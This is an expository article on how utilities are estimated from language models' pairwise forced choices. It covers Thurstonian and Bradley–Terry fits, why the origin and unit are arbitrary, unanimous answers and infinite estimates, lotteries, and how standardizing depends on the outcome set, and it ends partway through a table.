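# Origin, unit and comparability of utilities fitted to language model choices

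## How forced choices become fitted utilities

A fitted utility is a number that researchers estimate from a language model's choices. They first write short descriptions of possible states of the world, called outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak". They show the language model two outcomes at a time and record which one it picks. Then they fit a statistical model that gives each outcome a number, so that the gap between two numbers predicts how often the language model picks one outcome over the other.

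Psychologists and statisticians first developed this method for human judges. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, traces it to Louis Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment and names a related model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the method to language models on a large scale. They used the fitted utilities to reach their most discussed findings, about how a model trades lives in one country against lives in another and how similar different models' utilities are.

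### From single answers to a choice probability

Mazeika and colleagues use a forced-choice prompt that presents two options as observations about the world, asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and requires a reply of only "A" or "B". The model can't answer "neither" or "much better", so a single answer shows which option it prefers but not how strongly. To estimate strength, the researchers ask the same question repeatedly.

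Repetition helps because a language model's replies are partly random. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software draws one. At a temperature setting of 0, the software always picks the most probable option, while at 1 it draws according to the computed probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues usually ask each prompt ten times at temperature 1, then reverse the order of the two outcomes and ask ten more times. If the model chooses the kayak over "You receive $10" in 17 of the 20 answers, the estimated choice probability is 17/20, or 85%. Studies of human judges use the same calculation. For example, *Subjective Annotation for a Frame Interpolation Benchmark using Artefact Amplification* (2020) divides the number of times each option beat the other by the number of comparisons.

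The order of the options is reversed because language models can favour one position. In close comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-4o often picked "A" whichever outcome stood there, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". In the later version of their paper, for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as a way of expressing indifference when the format forbids it. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, it chose the same outcome in both orders. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into 50% for each outcome, as expected for indifference. They also found that, across a wide range of language models, utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict unseen choices better than those fitted without averaging.

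### Two formulas that turn utilities into probabilities

A random-utility model accounts for varying answers by giving each option's utility a random part. Each time a question is asked, the model draws a new utility for both options and selects the option with the higher draw.

The Thurstonian model also assumes that the draws follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Outcome x has mean utility μx and variance σx², and outcome y has μy and σy². *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), which assesses the evidence for feeling-like states in language models, describes the mean as the average value assigned to an option and the standard deviation σ as how variable or uncertain that valuation is. An outcome's fitted utility is its estimated mean.

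If the two draws are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². Outcome x wins whenever the difference comes out above zero. That gives the formula:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z. The formula divides the difference between the two mean utilities by the standard deviation of the random difference, then applies Φ to the result. If the means are equal, this gives Φ(0), which is 50%. If the means differ by 1, it gives 84% when the two variances add up to 1, but only 69% when they add up to 4, because noisier utilities change order more often.

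Many researchers simplify the model by giving every outcome the same variance, which is known as Thurstone's Case V, but they still have to choose its value. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer labels to stand next to points, sets each variance to 1/2. The variance of the difference is then 1, and the formula simplifies to P = Φ(μx − μy). Utilities on that scale are in noise units, meaning that the standard deviation of the random part of a utility difference equals one. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which measures the preferences of language models over 500 items with 12,500 comparisons, fixes σ at 1 for every item instead. The variance of the difference is then 2, so a fitted difference of 1 corresponds to a choice probability of 76%, compared with 84% when each variance is 1/2. Both choices are legitimate, but a reader who compares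 the two sets of utilities without checking the variance will misjudge one of them.

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ux − uy))

Here ux and uy are the utilities of outcomes x and y, and e is about 2.718. The odds of choosing x are the probability of choosing x divided by the probability of choosing y. Under the formula, the natural logarithm of these odds equals the utility of x minus the utility of y. A difference of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1, or a 73% probability of choosing x, and a difference of 2 means odds of 7.4 to 1, or 88%.

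The two curves look much alike, and a researcher who only wants a ranking will seldom care which one produced it. The choice matters somewhat for magnitudes. Thurstonian differences of 1 and 2 in noise units correspond to Bradley–Terry differences of 1.67 and 3.76. Because 3.76 is more than double 1.67, no single factor converts one scale exactly to the other.

### The design of the Utility Engineering study

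Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, assembled 500 outcomes. Some are small personal gifts, some are tasks ("You spend 3 hours creating an infographic on the history of mathematics"), and others are world events, from a rise in US interest rates to an asteroid that devastates the Earth. In the main text, they report using 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary. The appendix of the NeurIPS version lists 33 models as those used in most of the experiments, so anyone who needs the exact sample for a particular result should check that result.

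Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs. Twenty answers for each would come to about 2.5 million answers per language model. Mazeika and colleagues ask about 8,965 pairs instead, some 7% of the total, and from these they estimate 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. They choose the pairs as they go:

1. They start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears twice, put these to the language model, and fit a first Thurstonian model.
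2. Among the pairs not yet asked, they look for those whose fitted means lie close together (the lowest 10% of differences) and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far (the lowest 20%).
3. They draw up to 500 of these at random, ask them, and refit. If too few pairs qualify, they loosen the two limits, and if that still falls short they add random pairs.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until they have used up the budget.

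None of this is necessary with a smaller outcome set. Autenrieth presented all 10,296 pairs of 144 classroom scenarios to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, five times in each order.

To test a fit, Mazeika and colleagues set aside randomly chosen pairs and count how often the outcome with the higher fitted utility is also the one that the language model picks more than half the time. The figure is 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answers "A" or "B" at random. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses the same kind of check with a threshold of 85%, which all 28 of its fits pass. These results are good evidence that the utilities put outcomes in the right order, but much weaker evidence that the differences between utilities are the right size, because the check only covers which outcome is picked more often. If a language model picks the horse over the kayak 80% of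 the time, a fit that predicts 51% and a fit that predicts 99% both count as correct.

Choice data don't determine the origin or unit of the utilities, so whoever fits them must set both by some rule, and anyone who wants to use the magnitudes needs to know that rule. In the NeurIPS version, Mazeika and colleagues give the formula, the procedure for choosing pairs and its default settings, but their account of the fit doesn't include a rule for where zero lies or how large a difference of one is. They link to public code, which may well contain one.

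The utilities reported in the paper hint at how they were scaled. An illustration shows five outcomes with utilities between −0.76 and 0.92, and for one robustness check the researchers generated artificial utilities between −3 and 3 to match the scale of their real results. These ranges are consistent with a mean of zero and a variance of one over the outcome set, though other conventions could produce them too. A blog post that rebuilds the method, *extracting utility functions from llms*, does use mean zero and variance one. Its program subtracts the average of the means, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales the variances to match, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. This is one reader's implementation, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the original rule.

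### A running example with four outcomes

Suppose four outcomes from the study's published list have these utilities, measured in noise units so that P = Φ(difference): 0 for "You receive $10", 1 for a kayak, 2 for a horse and 3 for $500,000. These values are made up for illustration and don't come from a language model.

| Difference in utility | Pairs with this difference | Probability that the higher one wins | Expected answers for the lower one, out of 20 |
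|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kayak over $10, horse over kayak, $500,000 over horse | 84% | 3.2 |
| 2 | horse over $10, $500,000 over kayak | 98% | 0.5 |
| 3 | $500,000 over $10 | 99.9% | 0.03 |

Increasing the utility difference from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 84%. An increase to 2 raises it to 98%, and an increase to 3 adds only about two percentage points. This makes large differences hard to measure directly. With a difference of 3 between $500,000 and $10, all twenty answers will favor $500,000 about 97% of the time if they are independent, but a unanimous result is just as compatible with a difference of 5 or 10. The fit therefore has to estimate the difference by adding up the smaller steps from $10 to the kayak, from the kayak to the horse and from the horse to $500,000. This is why it is worth asking more questions about close pairs than about pairs that are far apart. For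 the same reason, a large fitted difference depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than a small one does.

Mazeika and colleagues concede that twenty answers give only a coarse estimate of a choice probability. Each answer moves the estimate by five percentage points. They report that twenty were still enough to identify the utilities, and that more answers changed the results very little.

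Position habits can distort the differences too, even after averaging. Suppose whichever outcome is option A gets a bonus of 1. The kayak, truly 1 above the $10, wins 98% of the time as option A (a difference of 2) and 50% of the time as option B (a difference of 0). The average is 74%, which under Φ corresponds to a difference of about 0.64. The kayak still ranks higher, but the difference has shrunk by more than a third. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. It would not happen if a position habit appears only where the language model is indifferent, as Mazeika and colleagues suggest, because the true difference there is zero.

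In the example, the utility of $500,000 is easy to interpret because $10 has a utility of 0 and the unit is the noise unit. A utility of 3 therefore means that the language model would pick the larger sum 99.9% of the time. But both formulas need the difference between two utilities to make a prediction. Someone who finds only the entry "You receive $500,000: 3" in a table of results has no second utility to subtract and no stated unit for the difference, so they can't tell what the 3 means.

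## What the choice data determine and what they leave free

Asking the language model more questions would not explain why $500,000 has a utility of 3. Choice probabilities depend only on the differences between utilities, divided by the size of the noise. Many different sets of utilities therefore predict exactly the same choices, and $500,000 could have a utility of 3 in one set, 80 in another and −12 in a third.

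### Why a shift and a stretch change nothing

Take any Thurstonian fit. Replace every mean μ by aμ + b and every standard deviation σ by aσ, where a is any positive number and b is any number at all. For two outcomes x and y, the quantity inside Φ becomes:

[(aμx + b) − (aμy + b)] / √(a²σx² + a²σy²)

= a(μx − μy) / [a√(σx² + σy²)] = (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)

The subtraction removes b and the division removes a, so the input to Φ and every probability stay the same. The multiplier a must be positive because a negative one would reverse the order of the outcomes and turn each 84% into 16%.

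In the running example, $10, the kayak, the horse and $500,000 have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.71. Multiplying the utilities by 10 and adding 50 gives 50, 60, 70 and 80, each with a standard deviation of 7.1. On either scale, the horse is chosen over the kayak 84% of the time.

Daly (2001), in *Independence, Homoskedasticity and Existence in Random Utility Models*, calls two models "indistinguishable" if they always predict the same choice probabilities. No test on observed choices can reject one in favour of the other, so any argument about which is better has to rest on something else. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the 1927 article that introduced his model, already assumed that the origin is arbitrary. He proposed using one item, such as a handwriting sample, as zero and its standard deviation as the unit.

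Economists who study how people choose between products or ways to travel have the same problem. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a statistical software manual that cites Train's 2009 textbook, gives the example of a commuter who takes either a car or a bus. The model has one constant for each, but only the difference between the constants affects the choice. Infinitely many pairs of constants therefore fit equally well, so the software sets one constant to zero.

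Fitted utilities contain more than a ranking. As Mazeika and colleagues note, a ranking alone determines utilities only up to a monotonic transformation, which means any stretching or squeezing that keeps the order. For example, the utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 50, 51 express the same ranking. Repeated answers rule out most of the alternative sets of utilities because they also show how often the model chooses the lower-ranked outcome.

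### When the formula already contains a unit

The Bradley–Terry formula has no σ. Doubling all utilities turns a difference of 1 into 2 and raises the predicted probability from 73% to 88%. The two versions therefore can't both fit the data, and only the shift b remains free.

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives each competitor a positive strength, and the ratio of two strengths gives the odds. The utilities used here are the logarithms of those strengths. Multiplying all strengths by the same number leaves the odds unchanged and adds the same constant to every utility. Hunter removes this freedom by requiring the strengths to add up to 1, but many other rules would work. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) considers rules that set a weighted sum of the utilities to zero, and requires only that the weights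 themselves don't add up to zero. Such rules include setting the utility of $10 to zero or setting the average utility to zero. Weights of +1 and −1 on two outcomes would not work, since adding a constant to both utilities leaves their weighted sum unchanged.

The researcher fixes the unit of Bradley–Terry utilities by choosing a curve with a particular amount of noise built in; the data do not fix it. *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire's teaching note on the version for several options, includes a scale factor that multiplies all the utilities in the formula. The data identify only the product of this factor and the coefficients that make up the utilities, so it is common to set the factor to 1. Bierlaire warns that the factor still exists. As the noise grows, choices approach a uniform random draw, and as it vanishes, the option with the highest utility is always chosen.

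An equal-variance Thurstonian model works in the same way. Once the researcher has set σ, doubling the utilities changes the predictions. But the chosen σ differs from study to study, and did so before language models existed. Thurstone's Case V uses the standard deviation of a single item as its unit, while he reports that the psychologist Edward Thorndike had used the standard deviation of the difference between two items. The scales differ by a factor of 1.41. The same finding, that the kayak beats $10 in 84% of answers, comes out as follows:

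| Convention | Utility of the kayak minus utility of $10 |
|---|---|
| Thurstonian, noise units (each variance 1/2) | 1.00 |
| Thurstonian, each variance 1 | 1.41 |
| Bradley–Terry | 1.67 |
| Thurstonian, each variance 50 | 10.00 |

With any of these conventions, a language model that answers more consistently gets larger utility differences. If it chose the kayak in 98% of answers instead of 84%, the fitted difference would double. The formula can't show whether the model now values the kayak more or only answers with less noise, which is a serious problem when comparing different models.

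### Order, ratios of differences, and noise units

The order of the outcomes doesn't depend on a or b. In both formulas, x has the higher utility exactly when the model picks x more than half the time.

Ratios of differences don't depend on a or b either, because the subtractions cancel b and the division cancels a. In the running example, the step from $10 to the horse is twice the step from $10 to the kayak, since (2 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 2. On the stretched scale, the ratio is (70 − 50)/(60 − 50), which is also 2.

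Ratios of the utilities themselves depend on where we place the origin. On the original scale, $500,000 has a utility of 3 and the kayak has 1, a ratio of 3. On the scale that runs from 50 to 80, the ratio is 80/60, or 1.33. If we subtract 2 from the original utilities, they become 1 and −1, and the ratio is −1. All of these scales predict identical choices, so the choice data can't establish that the model values the money three times as much as the kayak.

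The data also identify a difference in noise units, because this is another way of writing the choice probability. A probability of 84% corresponds to one noise unit and 98% to two. This is the closest thing to a natural unit that choices provide. But when outcomes have different variances, each pair has its own noise, √(σx² + σy²), and the distances no longer add up along the scale. The conversion from probability to distance also depends on the curve, and no single factor turns Thurstonian distances into Bradley–Terry ones. So even a ratio of differences is fixed only once the researcher has chosen a noise distribution.

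### Counting the unknowns when every outcome has its own variance

A fit to n outcomes has 2n parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. The origin and unit can be chosen freely, which removes two parameters and leaves 2n − 2 to estimate. The data for estimating them are n(n − 1)/2 choice probabilities, one for each pair of outcomes.

| Outcomes | Unknowns, 2n − 2 | Choice probabilities, n(n − 1)/2 |
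|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 500 | 998 | 124,750 |

With three outcomes, the unknowns outnumber the equations, so the utilities would be undetermined even if the probabilities were known exactly. Suppose the kayak beats $10 in 84% of answers, the horse beats the kayak in 84%, and the horse beats $10 in 98%. Utilities of 0 for $10, 1 for the kayak and 2 for the horse, with equal variances of 0.5, predict these results. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2.5, with variances of about 0.16, 0.84 and 1.41, predict them too. Shifting and stretching one set of utilities can't produce the other, because the kayak is halfway from $10 to the horse in the first set and 40% of the way in the second. The equations allow it to be anywhere between 37.5% and 62.5% of the way.

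Thurstone therefore gave four as the minimum number of items for this version of the model. The minimum is five if the random parts of two utilities may also be correlated, with the same unknown correlation for every pair. He pointed out that if every pair could have its own correlation, each new observation would add a new unknown, and no number of items would be enough. Mazeika and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the draws are independent. Daly shows that many patterns of variance and correlation produce the same distribution of utility differences, so their choice data can't in general confirm that assumption.

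Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a well-determined answer. Here are two fits for the four outcomes of the running example:

| Outcome | Utility, fit A | Variance, fit A | Utility, fit B | Variance, fit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.365 |
| Kayak | 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.635 |
| Horse | 2 | 0.500 | 2.230 | 0.879 |
| $500,000 | 3 | 0.500 | 3.639 | 1.106 |

The three steps are equal in fit A, but in fit B the top step is 41% larger than the bottom one and the better outcomes have noisier utilities. All six choice probabilities still match to within a hundredth of a percentage point, so it would take tens of millions of answers to tell the two fits apart.

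Adding more outcomes in the same range wouldn't help. If an outcome has utility u in fit A, fit B can give it a utility of ((u + 1)^1.4 − 1)/1.639 and a variance of 0.365 × (u + 1)^0.8, and the two fits' predictions agree to within about a hundredth of a point. A steady rise in noise from the bottom of the scale to the top can therefore produce nearly the same predictions as a change in spacing. An equal-variance model removes the ambiguity, but only by assuming that no such rise exists. Thurstone thought researchers should test that assumption before relying on it, and this example shows why a good overall fit isn't a sufficient test. It is unclear how much the ambiguity affects the published language-model utilities. The example starts from equal variances, and variances that differed irregularly between outcomes would be easier to detect from the choices.

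### Groups that were never compared

Suppose the researcher asks the model to choose between $10 and the kayak, and between the horse and $500,000, but never between items from different pairs. The answers give a distance of 1 within each pair but don't determine the distance from the kayak to the horse. Adding 100 to the utilities of both the horse and $500,000, or subtracting 100 from both, changes no prediction for any question asked.

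Hunter credits a 1957 paper by the mathematician Lester Ford with the observation that, without comparisons between the groups, there is no basis for rating a member of one against a member of the other. Each group has its own origin. With a Bradley–Terry or equal-variance model, one comparison between the groups can be enough to join them, provided the answers are not unanimous. If the model lets variances differ, each group also has its own unit, and one comparison isn't enough because it supplies one equation for two unknowns, the relative shift and the relative stretch.

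Software may still print numbers for all four outcomes on what looks like a single scale. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) calls the predicted probabilities for such cross-group pairs "arbitrary" because every value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well.

This matters whenever a study asks about only some of the pairs. In the Utility Engineering study, the random first set puts each outcome in only two pairs, so the outcomes will usually form several separate rings with no comparisons between them. The positions of the rings relative to each other in the first fit are then arbitrary. The later batches almost certainly connect the rings, because by the end the average outcome has been compared with about 36 others. But a study that makes fewer comparisons, or that asks about gifts in one session and world events in another,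 could leave some groups of outcomes unconnected.

### Outcomes that always lose

Connected comparisons still don't guarantee finite utilities. Suppose a language model prefers $10 to the asteroid that devastates the Earth in all 20 answers. Researchers usually fit utilities by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed answers as probable as possible. If the asteroid's utility is 1 noise unit below that of $10, the probability of 20 rejections is 3%. At 2 units it is 63%, at 3 units 97%, and at 4 units 99.9%. Lowering the asteroid's utility further always improves the fit slightly, so no finite value is best. Adding comparisons with other outcomes doesn't help if the model always rejects the asteroid in those too.

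Ford's 1957 paper shows that the Bradley–Terry model has finite estimates, unique once the origin is fixed, exactly when every division of the outcomes into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits the result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work as well. Another way to check the condition is to draw an arrow from the winner to the loser for every answer, so that a pair with mixed answers gets an arrow each way. The condition holds if you can travel along the arrows from every outcome to every other.

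The condition is about groups, so it can fail even when no single outcome loses all its comparisons. A language model might give plenty of mixed answers when comparing ten catastrophes with one another, and do the same for a hundred gifts, but never prefer a catastrophe to a gift. The data would then determine the spacing within each group well, but the gap between the groups would have no finite estimate. A single answer can change this. Suppose the only comparison across the groups is between one catastrophe and one gift, repeated 20 times. If the answers split 19 to 1, the estimated difference for that pair is 1.64 noise units, but if they split 20 to 0, it is infinite.

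*A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) shows that the same condition guarantees finite, unique estimates not only for the Bradley–Terry model but for a wider class of models with a suitably curved likelihood, including equal-variance Thurstonian models. It also finds that the condition is more likely to fail when utilities span a wide range or when only a small share of pairs is compared, both of which are true of the Utility Engineering study.

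Published tables nevertheless contain finite numbers, so when the condition fails, something other than the data must have set them. The optimizer, the program that searches for the best values, may have simply stopped. Each further step down improves the fit by less, until the improvement is too small for the program to continue. In the example with 20 rejections, a program that stops when the slope of the log-likelihood falls below 0.01 puts the asteroid about 3.7 noise units below $10. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 gives 4.2. Butler and Whelan note that when a fitting procedure reaches its limit on the number of steps, the usual reason is that some of the estimates don't exist.

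Another common rule is a penalty, a term that makes large utilities count against a fit. Suppose $10 is fixed at zero and the penalty on the asteroid's utility d is d²/(2τ²), subtracted from the log-likelihood. A small τ means a strong penalty. The same 20 unanimous answers then give:

| τ | Fitted distance of the asteroid below $10, in noise units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 3.31 |

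The language model is the same in all these rows. A hard limit on the size of utilities has a similar effect. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) proves that a best fit always exists if the utilities must stay within a finite range, but the utility of an outcome that always loses will then be at the edge of that range.

Penalties are reasonable, since an infinite utility would be useless for most purposes, but the resulting magnitude can mislead a reader who takes it for a measurement. In the first version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues describe their fitting procedure without naming a penalty or a stopping rule, but they include an optional last phase that can also affect the magnitude. It fills in labels for pairs that were never shown to the language model, wherever the fit predicts the winner with enough confidence, and then fits the model again. If these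 labels count as certain wins, the new fit tends to place the outcomes further apart than the real answers alone would.

A researcher can find the affected outcomes before fitting anything. Butler and Whelan sort pairs of outcomes by whether chains of wins connect them. If chains run in both directions, the predicted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they run in only one direction, the prediction is 0 or 1. If there is no chain, the prediction is arbitrary. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of outcomes. For 500 outcomes it is about 125 million, which takes a computer very little time. The researcher could then mark the entries in a table of utilities whose distance from the rest has no finite estimate.

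### How soon answers become unanimous

Unanimous answers are common even when the utilities of two outcomes differ only moderately. With a true difference of 1.5 noise units, the model picks the better outcome 93% of the time, and ten independent answers all agree about half the time.

| True difference, in noise units | Chance that 10 answers all agree with the true order | Chance that 20 do |
|---|---|---|
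| 1 | 18% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 79% | 63% |
| 2.5 | 94% | 88% |
| 3 | 99% | 97% |

A unanimous result still gives a lower limit on the true difference. If the difference were less than about 0.65, the chance of ten out of ten would be below 5%. For twenty out of twenty, the limit is about 1.1.

Thurstone warned in 1927 that proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable measures of distance, and worked out how much weight each should get. The curve relating distance to proportion is steep at 0.55, so an error in the proportion causes only a small error in the distance. At 0.99 the curve is nearly flat, and the same error in the proportion causes a much larger error in the distance. With 20 answers per pair, the standard error of the distance (the typical size of its sampling error) is about 0.28 noise units at a true probability of 0.55 and about 0.83 at 0.99. It would take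 roughly nine times as many answers to measure the distant pair as precisely as the close one.

The same calculation shows how much more precise a chain of closer comparisons is than a direct one. Each of the three steps from $10 to $500,000 has a standard error of about 0.34 with 20 answers, and their sum has a standard error of about 0.58. The direct comparison would have a standard error of about 1.9, and even that is optimistic, because unanimous answers give no finite estimate. If the outcome set has nothing between the worst gift and the mildest catastrophe, there are no close pairs from which to build a chain, and researchers would need to add intermediate outcomes.

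Utility differences estimated through chains also depend on the assumed noise distribution. Three steps at 84% each add up to 3 noise units in the Thurstonian model, which predicts that $10 is chosen over $500,000 once in about 740 answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, the same steps add up to log-odds of 5.0, which predicts once in about 150. Twenty answers can't distinguish these predictions, so the data give little basis for choosing between the curves where the choice matters most.

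Thurstone defined his scale as the spacing that makes judgments vary along a bell curve, rather than claiming to have found that they do, and called the scale "an artificial construct". He still thought the definition could fail a test. The spacing that gives one item a bell curve should also give its neighbours one, and a different distribution, such as a rectangular one, should then predict the observed proportions less well. The same kind of check can be applied to language-model choices, but it works best for outcomes a moderate distance apart, where the model sometimes chooses each one.

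### Choices between lotteries

Researchers can also estimate the spacing between utilities without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. They can offer the language model a lottery, a set of outcomes with stated probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues define the expected utility property as the requirement that a lottery's utility equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

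Suppose the model chooses between a horse for certain and a lottery that pays $500,000 with probability p and $10 otherwise. The researcher varies p until the model is indifferent. If the property holds, then at that point:

U(horse) = p × U($500,000) + (1 − p) × U($10)

Solving for p gives:

p = [U(horse) − U($10)] / [U($500,000) − U($10)]

The point of indifference is a ratio of utility differences. In the running example it is 2/3, which places the horse two thirds of the way from $10 to $500,000 in utility. A transformation that preserves only the order of the utilities would now change the predicted choices. Squaring the four utilities gives 0, 1, 4 and 9, which keeps their order but moves the predicted point of indifference to 4/9, or 44%.

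Lotteries can distinguish the two fits, which choices between sure outcomes could not do. Fit A puts the language model's point of indifference at 67% for the horse and 33% for the kayak, while fit B puts it at 61% and 27%. This check depends on the language model following the expected utility property. If its choices misweight the stated probabilities or avoid uncertainty as such, the lotteries will give the wrong spacing, and a disagreement with the utilities from sure outcomes won't show which of the two is wrong.

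Choices between lotteries don't determine the origin or the unit. If we replace U by aU + b in the equation for the horse, the b terms on the right have weights p and 1 − p, so they add up to b and cancel the b on the left. The factor a then divides out, leaving p unchanged. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed more generally in the 1940s that if an agent's choices between lotteries satisfy a short list of consistency conditions, a utility function exists whose expected value ranks all the lotteries, and it is unique up to a positive affine transformation. So even if an agent had perfectly consistent preferences over every conceivable lottery, the researcher would still have to choose a and b.

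## Standardizing by the mean and variance of the outcome set

Many researchers settle a and b by standardizing. They compute the mean m and the standard deviation s of the fitted utilities over the outcome set, and replace each fitted utility μ with a standardized score:

z = (μ − m) / s

The scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An outcome scores 0 if its utility equals the mean for the set, and 1 if it is one standard deviation above that mean.

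The variance of the outcome set measures how far apart the outcomes' utilities are, unlike the Thurstonian variance σ², which describes a single outcome. When researchers divide the utilities by s, the standard deviation across the set, they also have to divide every σ by s to keep the choice probabilities the same.

### Why researchers standardize

The rule works on any fit and doesn't require choosing which outcome has zero utility. It also removes differences between noise conventions, because a convention that multiplies the utilities by a constant multiplies s by the same constant, so the standardized scores are identical.

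*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) prompts a language model to adopt six personas, including an evil character, a slacker and a mathematician. It fits a separate Thurstonian model to each persona's choices over 6,000 tasks, and another to the language model's choices without a persona. The study standardizes utilities within each persona before comparing their averages by topic, for the usual reason that each fit is determined only up to a positive affine transformation.

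The drawback is that standardized scores no longer show how decisive a language model is. A model with utilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in noise units for $10, the kayak, the horse and $500,000 is close to indifferent, and picks $500,000 over $10 only 62% of the time. Yet its standardized scores are the same as those of the model in the running example, which makes that choice 99.9% of the time.

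Standardizing gives the fitted utilities a variance of one even if the answers were random. Mazeika and colleagues report an average confidence, meaning the probability of the favoured outcome averaged over pairs, of 58.7% for their simulated random respondent and 90.3% for GPT-4o. Standardizing both fits would hide this difference unless the researcher also published s in noise units, or the rescaled σ of each outcome.

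### How the scores change with the outcome set

Both m and s depend on which outcomes the researcher included. Let S and T be two outcome sets that share some outcomes, with means mS and mT and standard deviations sS and sT. An outcome in both sets has one fitted utility μ and two standardized scores, zS and zT. Rearranging the definition for set S gives μ = mS + sS·zS. Substituting this into the definition for set T gives:

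zT = (mS + sS·zS − mT) / sT = (sS/sT)·zS + (mS − mT)/sT

This is a positive affine transformation, so it preserves the order of the shared outcomes and the ratios of their differences. The derivation assumes that the shared outcomes keep the same underlying utilities. In practice, a researcher who adds outcomes asks new questions and refits the model, which will also move the estimates slightly.

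In the running example, the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.118. Adding the asteroid, with a stipulated utility of −9, lowers the mean to −0.6 and raises the standard deviation to 4.317.

| Outcome | Utility, in noise units | Score among four outcomes | Score with the asteroid added |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 3 | 1.34 | 0.83 |
| Horse | 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
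| Kayak | 1 | −0.45 | 0.37 |
| $10 | 0 | −1.34 | 0.14 |
| Asteroid | −9 | – | −1.95 |

The formula gives the same result. Here sS/sT is 0.259 and (mS − mT)/sT is 0.486, so the score of $10 becomes 0.259 × (−1.34) + 0.486 = 0.14.

The gap between $10 and $500,000 falls 74%, from 2.68 to 0.69, and the score of $10 changes from negative to positive. Yet the language model picks each of the four gifts over the others exactly as often as before. A reader who saw only the two columns of scores might conclude that the second model cares much less about money and has come to like receiving $10.

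Multiplying a standardized gap by s, expressed in noise units, and applying Φ recovers the choice probability. With the asteroid in the set, a gap of 0.69 corresponds to 3 noise units and a probability of 99.9%. In the four-outcome set, the same gap would correspond to 0.78 noise units and a probability of 78%. A standardized gap therefore can't be converted to a choice probability unless s is also reported.

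The calculations above divide the sum of squared deviations by the number of outcomes, n. Some software divides by n − 1 instead, which would give $500,000 a score of 1.16 rather than 1.34 in the four-outcome set. With 500 outcomes, the two methods give scores that differ by 0.1%.

### Which additions matter most

One asteroid has a large effect on a set of four, but most studies use far more outcomes. Suppose a set has n outcomes and the researcher adds one more, whose utility is d standard deviations from the old mean. The variance then changes by this factor:

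new variance / old variance = n/(n + 1) × (1 + d²/(n + 1))

The distance d is squared, so extreme outcomes affect the unit much more than moderate ones. Including an outcome makes the unit larger if it lies more than about one standard deviation from the mean, and smaller otherwise.

The asteroid lies 9.4 standard deviations below the mean of the four gifts. Adding an outcome that far from the mean to a set of 500 would increase s by 8%, which would shrink every gap between the other outcomes by about the same percentage. That change is small enough to ignore for many purposes, but adding ten such outcomes would increase s by 64%, even though they would make up only 2% of the new set. A researcher can therefore change the reported size of every other preference by including a few catastrophes.

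Near-duplicates usually work in the opposite direction. Suppose the original four outcomes are joined by nine more small boats, such as a canoe and a rowing boat, each with the same utility as the kayak. Most of the set is now close to the mean, so s falls from 1.118 to 0.662 and the gap between $10 and $500,000 grows from 2.68 to 4.53. The extra boats add almost no information about the language model and only give more weight to one point on the scale.

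This can easily happen when researchers write outcomes from a template. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, for example, many outcomes combine a kind of animal with the number saved, so the list includes saving one cockroach, two cockroaches and 60 cockroaches. Adding another number to the template would add another outcome for every species.

The mix of topics matters even if no single outcome is unusual. The mean of the whole set is the average of the topic means, weighted by the share of outcomes in each topic. The variance is the average variance within topics plus the variance between the topic means. Consider a set of gifts with a mean utility of 1 and catastrophes with a mean of −4, where the standard deviation within each topic is 1:

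| Share of catastrophes | Mean m | Standard deviation s | Score of an outcome with utility 0 | Standardized size of a 3-unit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.80 | −0.28 | 1.66 |
| 50% | −1.5 | 2.69 | 0.56 | 1.11 |

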